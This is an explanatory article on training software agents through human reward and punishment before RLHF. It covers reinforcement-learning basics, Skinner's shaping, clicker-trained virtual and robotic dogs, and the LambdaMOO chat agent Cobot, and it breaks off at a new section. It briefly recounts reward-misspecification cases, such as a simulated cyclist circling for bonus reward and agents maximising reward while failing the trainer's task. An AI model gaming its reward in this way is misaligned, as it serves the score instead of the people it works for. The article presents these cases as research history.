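# Software agents trained by human reward and punishment before RLHF

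## What does it mean to train a program by reward and punishment?

In interactive shaping, a person trains a software agent by watching it act and signalling, with a button, a mouse or a spoken word, whether what it just did was good or bad. The program records each signal as a number and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. Between about 2000 and 2017, several research groups built such agents, including virtual dogs, a chat agent in an online community, a simulated cook and a Tetris player. They took their methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Their work preceded reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies now use to train chatbots on people's judgements.

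In reinforcement learning, a formula normally computes the reward. Most of the difficulties in this work come from having a person give the reward instead, so this section starts with the standard version.

### A robot on a grid

The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), has an example that can be pictured as a small robot moving on a five-by-five grid. The robot's *state* is the square it stands on, and in every state it has four *actions*: north, south, east and west. After each action it receives a number called the *reward*. An ordinary move earns 0. A move that would take the robot off the grid earns −1 and leaves it where it is. The exceptions are two squares in the top row, A and B. Any action on A earns +10 and moves the robot four squares down, to the bottom row. Any action on B earns +5 and moves it two squares down.

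The robot's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Here the policy could be a table with 25 entries, and learning means changing the table. Nobody tells the robot the right move for each square, so it has to try moves and see what reward or punishment follows.

A reward covers a single step, and a good choice depends on what comes afterwards. Reinforcement learning deals with this by adding up the future rewards, each shrunk according to how far off it is:

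G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1. The *value function* gives the average G that the robot can expect from each state if it follows its policy. If γ is 0.9 and the robot moves at random, square A has a value of 8.8. This is less than its immediate reward of 10 because a robot on the bottom row is likely to bump into the wall.

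The values of neighbouring squares depend on one another. The centre square gives no reward, and its four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. Their average multiplied by 0.9 is 0.675, which rounds to the centre's value of 0.7. So the program can correct its estimate for one square from its estimates for the neighbouring squares, without playing out every possible future. Many programs keep a separate value for each action in each state, so they can choose an action by looking up the largest value. Q-learning is the best-known method of this sort.

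The best policy on this grid is to walk to A, drop to the bottom, climb back up and repeat, which earns +10 every five steps. Starting from A, this policy is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9⁵), or 24.4. If γ is 0 instead, the agent becomes *myopic*, meaning that only the next reward counts. A myopic robot standing beside A has no reason to step onto it, because that step earns 0 and the 10 comes one move later. It would learn to keep off the walls and otherwise wander.

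The grid task never ends, which makes it a *continuing* task. Without discounting, its total reward could grow without limit. An *episodic* task stops at some final state, such as the exit of a maze, and then starts again, and rewards from the new episode don't count towards the old one. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot gets no better at escaping, because an escape after ten thousand steps earns the same total reward as an escape after ten. If the robot instead received −1 for every step spent inside, faster escapes would earn a higher total reward.

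### A person in place of the formula

A person can replace the reward formula by watching the program on a screen and pressing one of two keys, "good" or "bad". Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call the resulting numbers *human reward*. The term includes punishment, which is human reward below zero. The person is the *trainer*. The program still receives numbers, so the same algorithm can use them, and several projects did roughly that.

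Unlike rewards computed by a formula, a human trainer's rewards and punishments arrive late, because people take time to react. A robot that makes several moves a second will have left the square the trainer is judging before the trainer presses the key. Human feedback is also sparse, because a trainer presses a key only now and then, while a formula returns a number at every step. When the trainer presses nothing, the silence might mean approval, indifference or inattention.

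Trainers also change their standards. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, report from informal observation that trainers seldom had one exact policy in mind. They had a set of acceptable policies, which could grow when a trainer got bored or shrink when the agent did better than expected. A trainer might then reward a move early in a session and punish the same move on the same square later.

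The hardest difference to engineer around is that the program has no access to the trainer's goal. Knox and Stone separate the *learning objective*, which the designer has the agent maximise, from the *task objective*, which is what the trainer wants done. In their example, a trainer wants a robot to come to her and rewards each action that fits that aim. Her task objective is the robot's arrival, while the robot's learning objective might be the largest possible sum of future reward. Whether maximising reward brings the robot to her depends on how she gives it and how far ahead the robot counts it. Knox and Stone found many cases in which an agent did well on its learning objective but badly at the task.

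The two objectives can also differ when a formula supplies the reward. To avoid this, Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a program for what you want achieved, not for following your ideas about how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. Human trainers mostly ignore this rule and give feedback on the moves themselves.

That habit does help with *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier action a reward was for. Marvin Minsky named the problem in 1961. In a game of draughts (checkers) where the only reward comes at the end, some of the moves won the game and others nearly lost it, and the final score does not distinguish them. Standard reinforcement learning solves this slowly, by passing value back from the end of the game through the positions that led there. A trainer who knows draughts can press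 "bad" as soon as the bad move happens. Knox and colleagues conjectured that such feedback largely removes the long-range problem and leaves the much smaller one of working out which of the last few actions the key press referred to. They offered this as a hypothesis to guide design. It assumes a trainer with foresight, since someone who cannot tell that a move will lose the game ten turns later cannot punish it on time.

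### Two meanings of "shaping"

Interactive shaping takes its name from a procedure that the psychologist B. F. Skinner called *shaping*. Skinner and some colleagues were trying to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. They waited to reward a swipe, but none came, so they began to reward anything that faintly resembled one, at first perhaps only a look at the ball, and then required closer and closer approximations. Within minutes, according to Skinner's account, which Sutton and Barto quote, the ball was bouncing off the walls of the box. A person training a program with two keys can do the same thing, praising a clumsy first attempt and later withholding praise for an equally clumsy one. Some of the variation in human reward is therefore deliberate, and a program that averages it out as noise loses part of what the trainer is teaching.

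Researchers in reinforcement learning often use "shaping" instead to mean adding a bonus to a programmed reward, to guide the agent before it has found the real reward by itself. The bonus can backfire. In a case quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), Randløv and Alstrøm were training a simulated cyclist in 1998 to ride to a goal. They gave the agent a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it, so it rode in circles.

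Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, for instance a higher number the nearer it lies to the goal. For a step from s to s′, pay a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Progress now adds a bonus and retreat subtracts one. If γ = 1, a trip round a circle adds and subtracts every potential once, so its bonuses sum to zero. With γ below 1 and a task that never ends, the discounted bonuses along any path add up to −Φ of the starting state. The agent cannot change that sum, so the bonus does not change the ranking of policies. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that a bonus of any other form can make a worse policy score highest unless the designer knows something further about the task. A trainer who cheers at each step forward and keeps quiet at each step back is giving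 a bonus that can do this, usually without knowing it.

### Why anyone wanted this

Knox and colleagues wanted people who cannot program to be able to teach an agent a new task. With shaping, a trainer writes no code and does not need to be able to do the task herself, as long as she can tell good performance from bad.

Learning by trial and error with no prior knowledge can also take hundreds to hundreds of thousands of attempts, and a robotic car cannot attempt a mountain road a thousand times. Faster processors do not help much, because a robot that acts ten times a second needs about 17 minutes to collect ten thousand samples, whatever chip it runs on. A few well-placed words of praise or blame might make many of those samples unnecessary.

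Nobody knows how to write some goals as a formula. For example, the regulars in a chat room recognise a welcome remark when they see one, but a programmer would struggle to define in advance what makes a remark welcome there.

Two alternatives to teaching by reward were demonstration and advice. In *demonstration*, the teacher performs the task and the program copies. ALVINN, a self-driving car that Dean Pomerleau described in 1989, used a neural network trained on recordings of a human driving to map camera images to steering positions. Demonstration works well when the teacher can do the task, but it is little use for a robot with more joints than a person can control at once, or for a helicopter if the teacher has never flown one. In *advice*, the teacher states a rule, such as which action to take when a certain condition holds. A rule carries far more information than a key press, but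 in 2009 most systems needed it written in a scripting or programming language. The one system that Knox and colleagues cite as accepting plain English worked in a single domain and relied on sentences that people had labelled by hand. Large language models have since removed most of this obstacle, so the difficulty of giving advice is now a weaker argument for shaping.

### Turing's machines and the projects that followed

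Alan Turing proposed teaching machines by reward and punishment half a century before these projects, and he noticed the method's main weakness. *Intelligent Machinery* (Turing, 1948), a report for the National Physical Laboratory, describes a "pleasure-pain system" whose design Sutton and Barto quote. When the machine reaches a situation for which it has no set action, it picks one at random and records the choice as tentative. A pain signal cancels all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them all permanent. This is a crude form of credit assignment, because each signal treats every recent choice the same way.

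Two years later Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, suggested building a program like a child's mind and then educating it. Events shortly before a punishment signal should become less likely to recur, and events before a reward signal more likely. Turing added that this did not presuppose any feelings in the machine. He reported teaching one such machine "a few things", but by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success. He then pointed out that if the teacher has no other channel, the pupil cannot receive more information than the total number of rewards and punishments. The grid robot has four possible moves on each of 25 squares, which gives 4²⁵ policies, so singling out one takes 50 bits. At one bit per key press, the trainer needs 50 presses even if none is wasted or mistaken. Demonstrating a move conveys two bits, because it picks out one of four. Turing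 proposed adding "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language, and reserving reward and punishment for teaching the machine to obey them.

The later projects came in roughly this order:

- **2001:** Isbell and colleagues publish results on Cobot, a chat agent that learns from the rewards and punishments of users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. A longer article follows in 2006.
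- **2002:** Blumberg and colleagues train a simulated dog, and Kaplan and colleagues a robotic one, by clicker training, in which a click that the animal has learned to associate with food marks the moment of a desired act.
- **2006:** Thomaz and Breazeal let people train a simulated cook in Sophie's Kitchen, a virtual kitchen with a Q-learning agent.
- **2008:** Knox and Stone publish a Tetris player built on TAMER, a framework in which the agent learns to predict its trainer's reward and picks the action with the highest prediction.
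- **2011:** Suay and Chernova, León and colleagues, and Pilarski and colleagues apply human reward to simulated and physical robots.
- **2014:** Knox and Stone compare different learning objectives for human reward in six experiments.
- **2017:** Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind train agents on a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of short video clips, which sets the pattern for RLHF.

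## How were virtual dogs trained with a clicker?

Sutton and Barto's grid robot starts with a complete list of its squares and moves, and only has to learn which move suits which square. A puppy isn't told which noises are commands or which of its movements count as tricks, but its owner can still teach it to sit at a word. Around 2000, two research groups tried to teach programs this way by copying professional dog trainers. Bruce Blumberg's Synthetic Characters group at the MIT Media Lab worked with animated dogs on a screen, while Frédéric Kaplan and colleagues worked with AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot.

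### What the click does for a real dog

A clicker is a small metal device that makes a short, sharp sound. Keller and Marian Breland were the first to use one on dogs, according to Behavior Analysis History's *Modern Training and Clicker Training for Pet Owners*. They used a tin toy cricket. Kaplan and his colleague Pierre-Yves Oudeyer describe the modern procedure in *Training of autonomous robots*, their patent on training robots the same way. The trainer first clicks and gives the dog a treat, 20 to 50 times, until the dog gets visibly excited at the sound alone. She can then teach a trick through Skinner's shaping, with clicks instead of food at the intermediate steps. To get a clockwise spin, she clicks whenever the dog moves its head slightly to the right. Once it does that consistently, she clicks only when its body starts to turn as well. She keeps raising the standard until the dog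 completes a full circle and gets the treat.

A clicker trainer introduces the command only after the dog has learned the trick, saying the word just before or just after the dog performs it. From then on, she rewards the dog only for doing exactly the right thing on command. Many owners instead repeat "sit" while they push the dog's rear to the floor. The dog often hears the word while it is still standing, has to divide its attention between the word and the posture, and can't tell which part of its behaviour the word refers to.

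Shaping is slow if the dog never does anything resembling the trick. One remedy is *luring*, in which the trainer moves a treat or toy in front of the dog's nose so that the dog follows it into the desired pose. Luring works well for poses and very simple movements, but not for much else.

The click helps with credit assignment because it is faster than food. A treat takes a few seconds to reach the dog's mouth, and by then the dog may have stopped turning, looked up and stepped towards the trainer. If food were the only signal, any of these actions might have earned it. The click marks one moment, so the treat can come later.

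Psychologists have disagreed about whether this explains the method's success. Smith and Davis (2008) and *How clicker training works* (Feng, Howell and Bennett, 2016) both discuss three hypotheses: the click may become a reward in its own right through its pairing with food, it may mark the act that earned the food, or it may fill the gap until the food arrives. Karen Pryor, a dolphin trainer who helped to popularise clickers for dogs, held that dogs learn slowly from food alone because they lack the clear signal. Smith and Davis tested dogs on a simple task and found that the clicker did not shorten training, although the clicker-trained dogs kept performing for longer once the rewards stopped. A click might still save time in shaping complicated behaviour, where it may be harder for a dog to tell which act earned the food. The result does suggest that Pryor's claim was too broad, but the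 designers of virtual dogs had no reason to doubt it around 2000.

### A dog with needs of its own

Yoon, Burke and colleagues (2000) presented the MIT group's early clicker-trained character, Sydney K9.0, in *Interactive Training for Synthetic Characters*. They thought that simply adding a standard learning algorithm to an animated character would "break the illusion of life", because the algorithm would ignore what the character wanted. Clicker training relies on an animal's existing desires, so they built the training into the same software that handled Sydney's motivations. A module called DogEar passed real sounds, such as voice commands, to the character's perception system, so the trainer could talk to Sydney instead of typing.

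The group's next dog was Duncan, an animated Highland terrier who herded sheep. MIT Media Lab's *Duncan the Highland Terrier* describes a multi-year project to see how close a synthetic dog could come to a real one in common sense, learning and empathy. The researchers also worked with real dogs. In *Rover@Home*, Blumberg, Resner, their colleagues and the animal trainer Gary Wilkes put a clicker under computer control so that owners could interact with their dogs from a distance.

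Duncan's software resembles the standard reinforcement learning of the grid robot in outline, but it keeps more detailed records. Burke (2001), in *It's about Time*, a master's thesis from the group, sets out one version. The program sorts incoming information with a tree of detectors. A general detector for human speech, for instance, has branches for particular utterances such as "sit" and "down". Each entry in the dog's repertoire then combines an action with the conditions for using it. The conditions can include an object, such as a sheep, and a trigger, such as a sound. The entry also has a list of predictions about what will follow and after how many seconds. A prediction's *reliability* is its share of successes:

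reliability = successes / (successes + failures)

The dog has internal drives, including hunger. When the dog is hungry, the program gives more value to an action that reliably predicts food. The program also generates new combinations of actions and objects to try, so the dog can discover ones that nobody has rewarded yet.

### Teaching the dog to beg

Burke describes clicker training in three phases. The example here follows his, but the numbers are invented. A trainer wants Duncan to beg when she says "beg".

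The trainer begins by clicking and giving food. Food is an important event that none of the program's predictions account for, so the program searches recent events for a possible cause, favouring those that were striking and close in time, as the click was. It records a prediction that food follows a click, and the delay between them, which it adjusts as more examples come in. The program also searches for a cause of the click itself. If the trainer clicks at random during this phase, any prediction it forms about what causes the click will fail often enough for the program to delete it.

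When the dog later happens to beg, the trainer clicks. The click now has value because it predicts food, so the program again looks for a recent cause and finds the begging. It records a prediction that begging produces a click, and a hungry Duncan starts to beg more often. If the program had attributed the click to another recent action, the dog would have repeated that one instead. Burke compares such repetition to superstition, and it lasts until enough failures have lowered the prediction's reliability. He also connected the predictions to the dog's emotional state, so the program registers anticipation before an expected event and disappointment if it doesn't occur.

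Next, the trainer says "beg" on some occasions and clicks only if the dog begs in response. Suppose Duncan has already begged ten times and earned a click every time. He then begs ten more times, alternately with the word and without it, and earns five clicks. The overall reliability of begging is now 15/20, or 0.75, but over the last seven attempts it is only 3/7, or 0.43. When the gap between the overall and recent figures passes a threshold, the program looks for a condition that separates the successes from the failures. All five begs that accompanied the word succeeded, so the program adds a more specific prediction, that begging *on hearing "beg"* produces a click. The general prediction keeps failing, and the program eventually deletes it.

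The trainer never punishes the dog in this procedure, because an attempt that earns no click already counts as a failure. Silence is ambiguous in most training by human reward, but not here. The drawback is that a trainer who looks away while Duncan begs correctly unintentionally lowers the reliability of begging.

The thesis also contains learning curves, but they are for a different creature, which had no trainer. Goatzilla, a sheep-eating monster, lived in a world where kicking a feeder made sheep appear. Burke recorded 20 kicks at the feeder, at rocks and at a human. On the fifth, Goatzilla kicked a rock and sheep happened to appear soon afterward, so the program wrongly counted the kick as a success. The program still identified the feeder as the relevant object at the seventeenth kick. So it could recover from a false reward, at least in a world with few distractions and a feeder that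 was otherwise more dependable than a human trainer.

### Learning the word, the trick and the connection together

The begging example assumes that Duncan can already tell "beg" apart from other sounds and already knows how to beg. *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters* (Blumberg 2002), the group's best-known paper, drops both assumptions. Its dog could learn to recognise new sounds as cues and build new actions from its own movements. It also had to learn which action to use on which cue. In reinforcement learning terms, the program had to discover its states and actions as well as the values that connect them. This looks much harder than the grid robot's problem. Blumberg's main claim is that each part becomes easier if the program learns them all together, because the same reward can be evidence about every part.

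In Blumberg's design, the program uses the trainer's rewards to label spoken cues. If the trainer says "down" and clicks when the dog lies down, the program can treat the sound it has just detected as an example of the cue for lying down. After a few more rewarded examples, it has a model of how this trainer says the word. It doesn't need to model sounds that make no difference to reward, such as background conversation. Speech recognisers are usually built by collecting many recordings and having people label each one, so a programmer would need to know the trainer's vocabulary in advance, and the trainer would have to stick to it. With Blumberg's method, any sound that the program can tell apart from others could serve as a command.

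The dog can learn new movements in a similar way. Its *motion space* is the set of poses its body can take and the movements between them. An action the dog already knows, such as sitting, is a path through these poses. If something draws the dog along an unfamiliar path and a reward follows, the program can store that path as a new action. The dog can then repeat the action and learn a cue for it, like any other trick. Because the path is made up of movements the animators have already created, the new action still looks like a dog moving.

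The trainer can lure the dog along such a path. While she leads its nose towards the floor, the program is carrying out the action "follow the hand". A simple learner would credit that action when the click came, so the dog would get better at following hands, even though the trainer believes she has rewarded it for lying down. Blumberg's program assigns credit as the trainer would, based on the path the body took. If the path matches an action the dog already has, that action gets the credit, and an unfamiliar path can become a new action.

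This rule amounts to a guess about what the trainer meant. It works because the designers knew that dog trainers conventionally use a lure to get a dog into a pose and then reward the pose. A trainer who wanted the dog to follow her hand would have trouble teaching it to do so. Sharing one reward among several learners also means that one mistimed click can spoil several records. If the trainer clicks half a second late, the program may store the wrong movement, attach it to the wrong sound and raise the value of the pair.

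### Joining tricks into sequences

The 2002 dog learned single actions on command. *Sequence Learning by Backward Chaining in Synthetic Characters* (2005) extended the framework to sequences. In *backward chaining*, an animal trainer teaches the last step of a routine first and then adds the step before it. To teach a dog to spin and then sit, she first rewards sitting. Once the dog sits reliably, she rewards sitting only if the dog has spun first. Each new step leads to one the dog already knows. Value spreads backwards on the grid in a similar way, except that here the trainer decides when to add each step.

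Such a routine violates the *Markov property*, an assumption that most reinforcement learning depends on. The property holds if the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next, without knowing how the agent got there. The grid has this property because square A gives +10 whichever way the robot reached it, but the dog's routine lacks it because sitting earns a reward after a spin and nothing after a walk. The program ran an approximate test for this property while the dog was acting. When the reward for an action depended on what came before it, and a particular sequence reliably led to reward, the program turned the whole sequence into a single new action. The trainer could then attach a spoken command to it.

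The paper reports that the dog learned sequences from only a few examples. An ordinary Q-learning agent could also learn to spin before sitting, but only if its designer included the previous action in the state description. Including every possible history would make the agent's table of values enormous. The 2005 program avoided this by adding a sequence only when the rewards justified it.

### A robot dog that digs

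*Robotic clicker training* (Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2002) started instead from behaviours the robot could already perform. AIBO came with a very large set of programmed behaviours, some of which, like special dances and gymnastic moves, an owner would almost never see. The owner had to get AIBO to perform one of them and then give the behaviour a name.

The researchers first had a prototype perform random behaviours, and the trainer said "sit" whenever it sat. The waits became too long when there were many behaviours to name. Clicker training shortens the search by letting the trainer guide it. The researchers arranged the behaviours in a graph, with lines between those that could follow one another and a probability for each transition. They then gave the robot two signals. When it heard "good", which served as the click, it tried behaviours close to the current one in the graph.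 When it heard "Bravo" or felt a pat on the head, it stopped searching and recorded what it had done. The owner could teach it a personal word to use in place of "good" by following that word with "Bravo" more than 30 times, or, more quickly, by pressing the robot's left front foot twice and then saying the word.

*Training of autonomous robots* describes how a trainer teaches AIBO to dig, which the robot does sitting down, with its left front paw. When the robot sits, she says "good", and it starts trying behaviours that begin from a sitting position. She stays quiet when it pushes with both front legs, but says "good" again when it lifts its left paw as if to wave hello, because that is the paw it digs with. When it digs, she says "Bravo". The robot then expects a name for the behaviour. She says "dig", the robot signals that it has heard a new word, and she repeats it. If the repetition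 doesn't match, the robot hangs its head and she can try again.

Rewarding approximations can greatly reduce the number of attempts a trainer needs. Suppose each behaviour leads to five others and the one she wants is three steps away, making it one of 125 possible endings. If the robot chose among those endings at random, she would wait for 125 attempts on average. If she can say "good" at each step and the robot then explores from there, she needs about five attempts per step, or 15 in all. AIBO's real graph was less regular, but this reduction is the reason for rewarding approximations.

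The trainer approved of sitting, waving and digging, so the name "dig" could refer to the last behaviour or to the whole routine. When told to "dig", the robot performs all three. If the trainer says "Bravo", it keeps the sequence. Otherwise it tries a shorter version, and it may end up with digging alone. This resembles the credit problem in Blumberg's luring, but Blumberg's program uses a built-in rule, while the robot relies on the trainer's response. Testing takes longer, but it works even for trainers with unusual intentions.

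*Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) had already described a mobile robot that learned several tasks when a trainer shaped its innate behaviours, so the patent's survey of training methods was not quite right to list shaping as "not used yet" for autonomous robots. Kaplan and Oudeyer added a separation between the click and the final reward, and a procedure that a pet owner could follow.

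### Did the training work?

None of these projects established how well an ordinary person could train the dog. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) called the techniques behind Blumberg's and Kaplan's dogs novel and significant, but pointed out that neither group had evaluated its system with an explicit performance metric. They also thought it unclear whether the methods would work on more complex tasks. They had tested their own framework, TAMER, on scored games.

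The criticism is partly unfair, because the MIT group was not trying to get a high score. *Learning in Character* (Blumberg, 2001) treats the ability to learn from experience, and to change visibly as a result, as fundamental to a compelling animated character. *Synthetic Characters, MIT Media Lab* (Burke, 2026), looking back after 25 years, says the question in 1999 was what makes a creature feel present. A dog that learned a trick in the fewest possible clicks but looked mechanical would have failed by that standard. The group also had real dogs as a standard. Burke's thesis explains that people can compare a virtual dog with a live one, but can't judge how close a cartoon creature comes, because its makers can have it behave however they like.

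By that standard, the evidence is still thin. Burke compared his program with many findings from animal conditioning, but he had not yet set up some of the experiments, and for those he only explained how the program should behave. Blumberg presented the 2002 design as practical and easy for people to train, and the 2005 paper on sequences was written with non-expert teachers in mind. The researchers could have tested such claims by counting how many clicks a newcomer needs to teach a roll and how often the dog then rolls on command. Burke's account of clicker training and the AIBO patent each describe an example with an unnamed trainer, but neither gives a success rate for people outside the laboratory.

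The omission matters most for the robot, because AIBO's trainer has to judge whether one behaviour is a step towards another, and her judgement has to agree with the graph. Waving a paw seems close to digging if you think about which leg moves, but not if you think about what the dog is trying to do. Kaplan and Oudeyer knew that people would see some of these transitions very differently, and they wrote that the method's success depended on how well the graph matched the trainer's view. They proposed raising the probability of any transition that the trainer followed with "good", so that the graph would gradually adapt to the robot's owner. The people who drew the graph are poorly placed to test this match, because they already know which behaviours it connects.

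Knox ran into the same limitation later. He was the only person who trained the robot Nexi, and *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013) acknowledges that this limits the evaluation. He taught Nexi several different behaviours instead of maximising a fixed score, and the paper presents that variety as a kind of evidence that earlier TAMER experiments had lacked. By the same reasoning, the range of tricks that the virtual dogs could learn shows that the mechanisms were flexible, though not that a stranger could use them.

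Neuroscience News' *Animal Training Techniques Teach Robots New Tricks* describes a later experiment at Washington State University in which people who were not programmers trained a virtual dog with rewards and punishments. The dog moved slowly when it was uncertain what to do and sped up as its confidence grew, so the trainers could see when it needed clearer guidance. The MIT group had cared about the dog's visible behaviour for the sake of the illusion, but in this experiment it also helped people teach the dog.

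## What did Cobot learn from the users of LambdaMOO?

For five months in 2000, anyone who entered a busy online chat room could reward or punish a program called Cobot, and 254 people did. A group based mainly at AT&T Labs, including Charles Isbell and Michael Kearns, had built it to join in conversations and learn which of its remarks people liked. Unlike the virtual dogs, which had one trainer at a time, Cobot had many trainers with different tastes, who had come to talk to their friends. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) counts Cobot among the first reinforcement learning systems with people in the loop. Duncan's trainer only clicked or stayed quiet, but Cobot's users could also punish it, and *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls it the first software agent to learn from both reward and punishment.

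### A house made of text

LambdaMOO is a *MUD*, or multi-user dungeon, a virtual world made of text and shared by many people over the internet. Players of most early MUDs fought monsters and collected skills, but people came to LambdaMOO mainly to talk and build things. Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox PARC, started it in 1990 with a copy of his house, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *LambdaMOO*. Its users extended the house into a mansion with gardens, underground caverns and a miniature town on the model railway in the guest bedroom. They could also vote on how it was run, because Curtis had promised to carry out any workable petition that won two-thirds of the vote.

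Users act by typing *verbs*. If someone types "comfort buster", everyone in the room reads that she comforts Buster. Users wrote most of these verbs themselves, in a programming language that they could use without leaving the room. The living room's couch was only a phrase in the room's description until somebody programmed one that people could sit on, shove each other off and lose things in. By 2000 LambdaMOO had 118,154 objects and about 5,000 active user accounts. Some objects talked, including a bartender and the Cockatoo, a bird that repeated what it overheard. The regulars were therefore used to talking objects, and many could program one.

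Cobot logged in the way a human user does and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a central public space next to the closet where guests tended to appear. Between five and twenty people were usually there, and someone spoke or acted about every eleven seconds. To prepare, Isbell had spent several months there as a user called HFh, making friends, learning the etiquette and asking what people would think of an agent like Cobot.

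### Cobot before it could learn

At first Cobot could only answer one or two questions about why it was there, and about 3 in every 1,000 events in the room involved it. After it had spent a month counting who used which verbs on whom, users could ask it who behaved like them, or about their relationship with a particular person. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) reports that Cobot's share of events then rose to more than 50 in 1,000, over twice that of the next most popular occupant. The researchers later let it chat by searching long documents for sentences that shared words with what a user had just typed. The first document they used was the Unabomber's manifesto, and one user complained to Isbell that he was turning Cobot into a communist.

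The statistics changed how people behaved. A user called Gabaldon learned that Sparklebug was seventh on Gabaldon's list of playmates, while Gabaldon was only nineteenth on Sparklebug's, and publicly announced that the two could not play together so much any more. Cobot also had a playmate list, which ranked people by how often they interacted with it. Users competed to climb this list or to become the "most hugged", and Sparklebug boasted of having worked "SO hard" to overtake HFh. The researchers had encouraged this rivalry by adding relative rankings to Cobot's answers after seeing how people reacted to the statistics, but they had not expected it to go so far.

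Other users complained about *spam*, meaning unwanted text that filled everyone's screen. Cobot whispered its answers by default, but people could ask it to reply aloud, and some did so repeatedly. The researchers gave users a "silence" verb that stopped Cobot from speaking aloud to anyone for a random length of time, although it could still whisper. They also let a group of trusted regulars order it to ignore a particular person. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in a longer article with the same main title, also mention an opt-out verb that removed a user from Cobot's statistical models. Even so, some people disliked what Cobot had done to the Living Room. The researchers had some evidence that its presence had increased the overall amount of interaction there, but people trying to hold a conversation might not have considered that an improvement.

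### Nine things to do

Until then Cobot had seldom spoken unless somebody spoke to it first. On 10 May 2000 the researchers let it act on its own initiative and used reinforcement learning to decide what it did. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, list nine actions:

- staying silent;
- four ways of starting a topic: proposing to discuss sports, proposing to discuss politics, or quoting a sentence from the sports or the politics section of the *Boston Globe*;
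- two kinds of *roll call*, one built from a noun and the other from a verb phrase in the recent conversation;
- a comment on the state of the room, such as "It sure is quiet";
- introducing two users who had never interacted in front of it.

A roll call is a LambdaMOO word game. Someone who is tired of hearing about Monica Lewinsky types "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL", and everybody who feels the same way joins in. Cobot's list of possible actions also included silence, so users who found it annoying could in principle teach it to say nothing. The researchers had first tried the system in a private room with a few friendly users, partly to find out how often it could speak without irritating people. In public it chose an action about every three and a half minutes.

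Users trained Cobot with two new verbs, "reward" and "punish", which they could use at any time. Cobot also counted some verbs that people already used to show approval or disapproval, such as "hug" and "spank", as reward or punishment, but gave them less weight. Users had been hugging and spanking Cobot since long before it could learn from them. Counting these verbs made training feel natural, but it also let people train Cobot without intending to.

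The program credited all feedback to the last action that Cobot had taken on its own initiative, then passed some of the credit back to earlier actions, as is usual in reinforcement learning. Because these actions were minutes apart, it mattered little that people were slow to react. But between them Cobot still answered questions and returned hugs, and it did not tell users which actions it had taken on its own initiative. Suppose Cobot remarks on how quiet the room is. A minute later a user asks it who behaves like her, enjoys the answer and hugs Cobot. The program records the hug as approval of the remark. Isbell and colleagues knew this would happen and called such feedback a source of noise, but they did not report how much there was.

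Hugs were probably the least reliable signal, because a user who wanted to climb the playmate list had a reason to hug Cobot whatever it had just said. The "silence" verb was a strong sign of disapproval, but the researchers did not list it among the punishments, so Cobot may have learned nothing when a user silenced it for starting too many roll calls.

To choose an action, the program first described the social scene as a set of numbers called *features*. Some measured how fast the user in question was producing events and how many of that user's favourite playmates were present. Others covered the recent use of eight groups of verbs (grinning and smiling formed part of one group), the pace of the whole room, which room Cobot was in, and whether it had already used its current roll call. The program then kept a weight for each pairing of a feature with an action. Writing x for the features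 and w for the weights, each action a gets a score:

score(a) = w₁ₐx₁ + w₂ₐx₂ + …

An action with a higher score is more likely to be chosen. For example, if the feature for a repeated roll call has a negative weight for roll calls, Cobot becomes less likely to repeat one. One extra feature, the *bias*, always equals 1, so its weights represent the user's general taste. All the weights started at zero, so every action was equally likely at first.

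Many of Cobot's features were rates and percentages that can take any value, so it could not use a table like the grid robot's. Instead it learned by a *policy gradient* method, which repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction estimated to bring more reward. If a user rewards a roll call while the room is busy, the weights that favour roll calls in busy rooms go up, and Cobot becomes more likely to start one the next time the room is busy, even if the scene is not exactly the same. Because Cobot simply added up its features, it could not learn a preference that depends on a particular combination of them, such as liking roll calls in a busy room only when one's friends are away.

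### A separate learner for each user

Cobot learned a separate value function and policy for each user, and at each moment it acted on a mixture of the policies of the users present.

The researchers had three reasons for this. The most basic was that people differ, so a program that did not know who was in the room could not please them. In Cobot's earlier experience, "zap", a verb that gives someone a static shock, had been a friendly greeting from some users and a sign of extreme displeasure from others. Isbell and colleagues could have added each person's presence to the list of features, but then the program would have had to learn that identity mattered more than, say, the pace of the conversation.

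A single learner shared by all users would also have learned too slowly. About 250 users could each be present or absent, which gives 2²⁵⁰ possible combinations, and Cobot was getting fewer than 700 pieces of feedback a month. Users who saw no effect from their training would soon have given up. Giving each user a separate learner kept each learning problem small.

The researchers also expected a few enthusiasts to provide far more feedback than everyone else, and did not want them to decide how Cobot behaved for the whole room. One person did go on to supply nearly a fifth of all the feedback. With a separate policy for each user, heavy training could make Cobot surer of what that person liked without giving them a larger say in its behaviour.

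The drawback of this design is that one user's training doesn't help anyone else. Even if the first fifty users had all punished the political headlines, Cobot would not have predicted that the fifty-first would dislike them.

### Shelton's voting scheme

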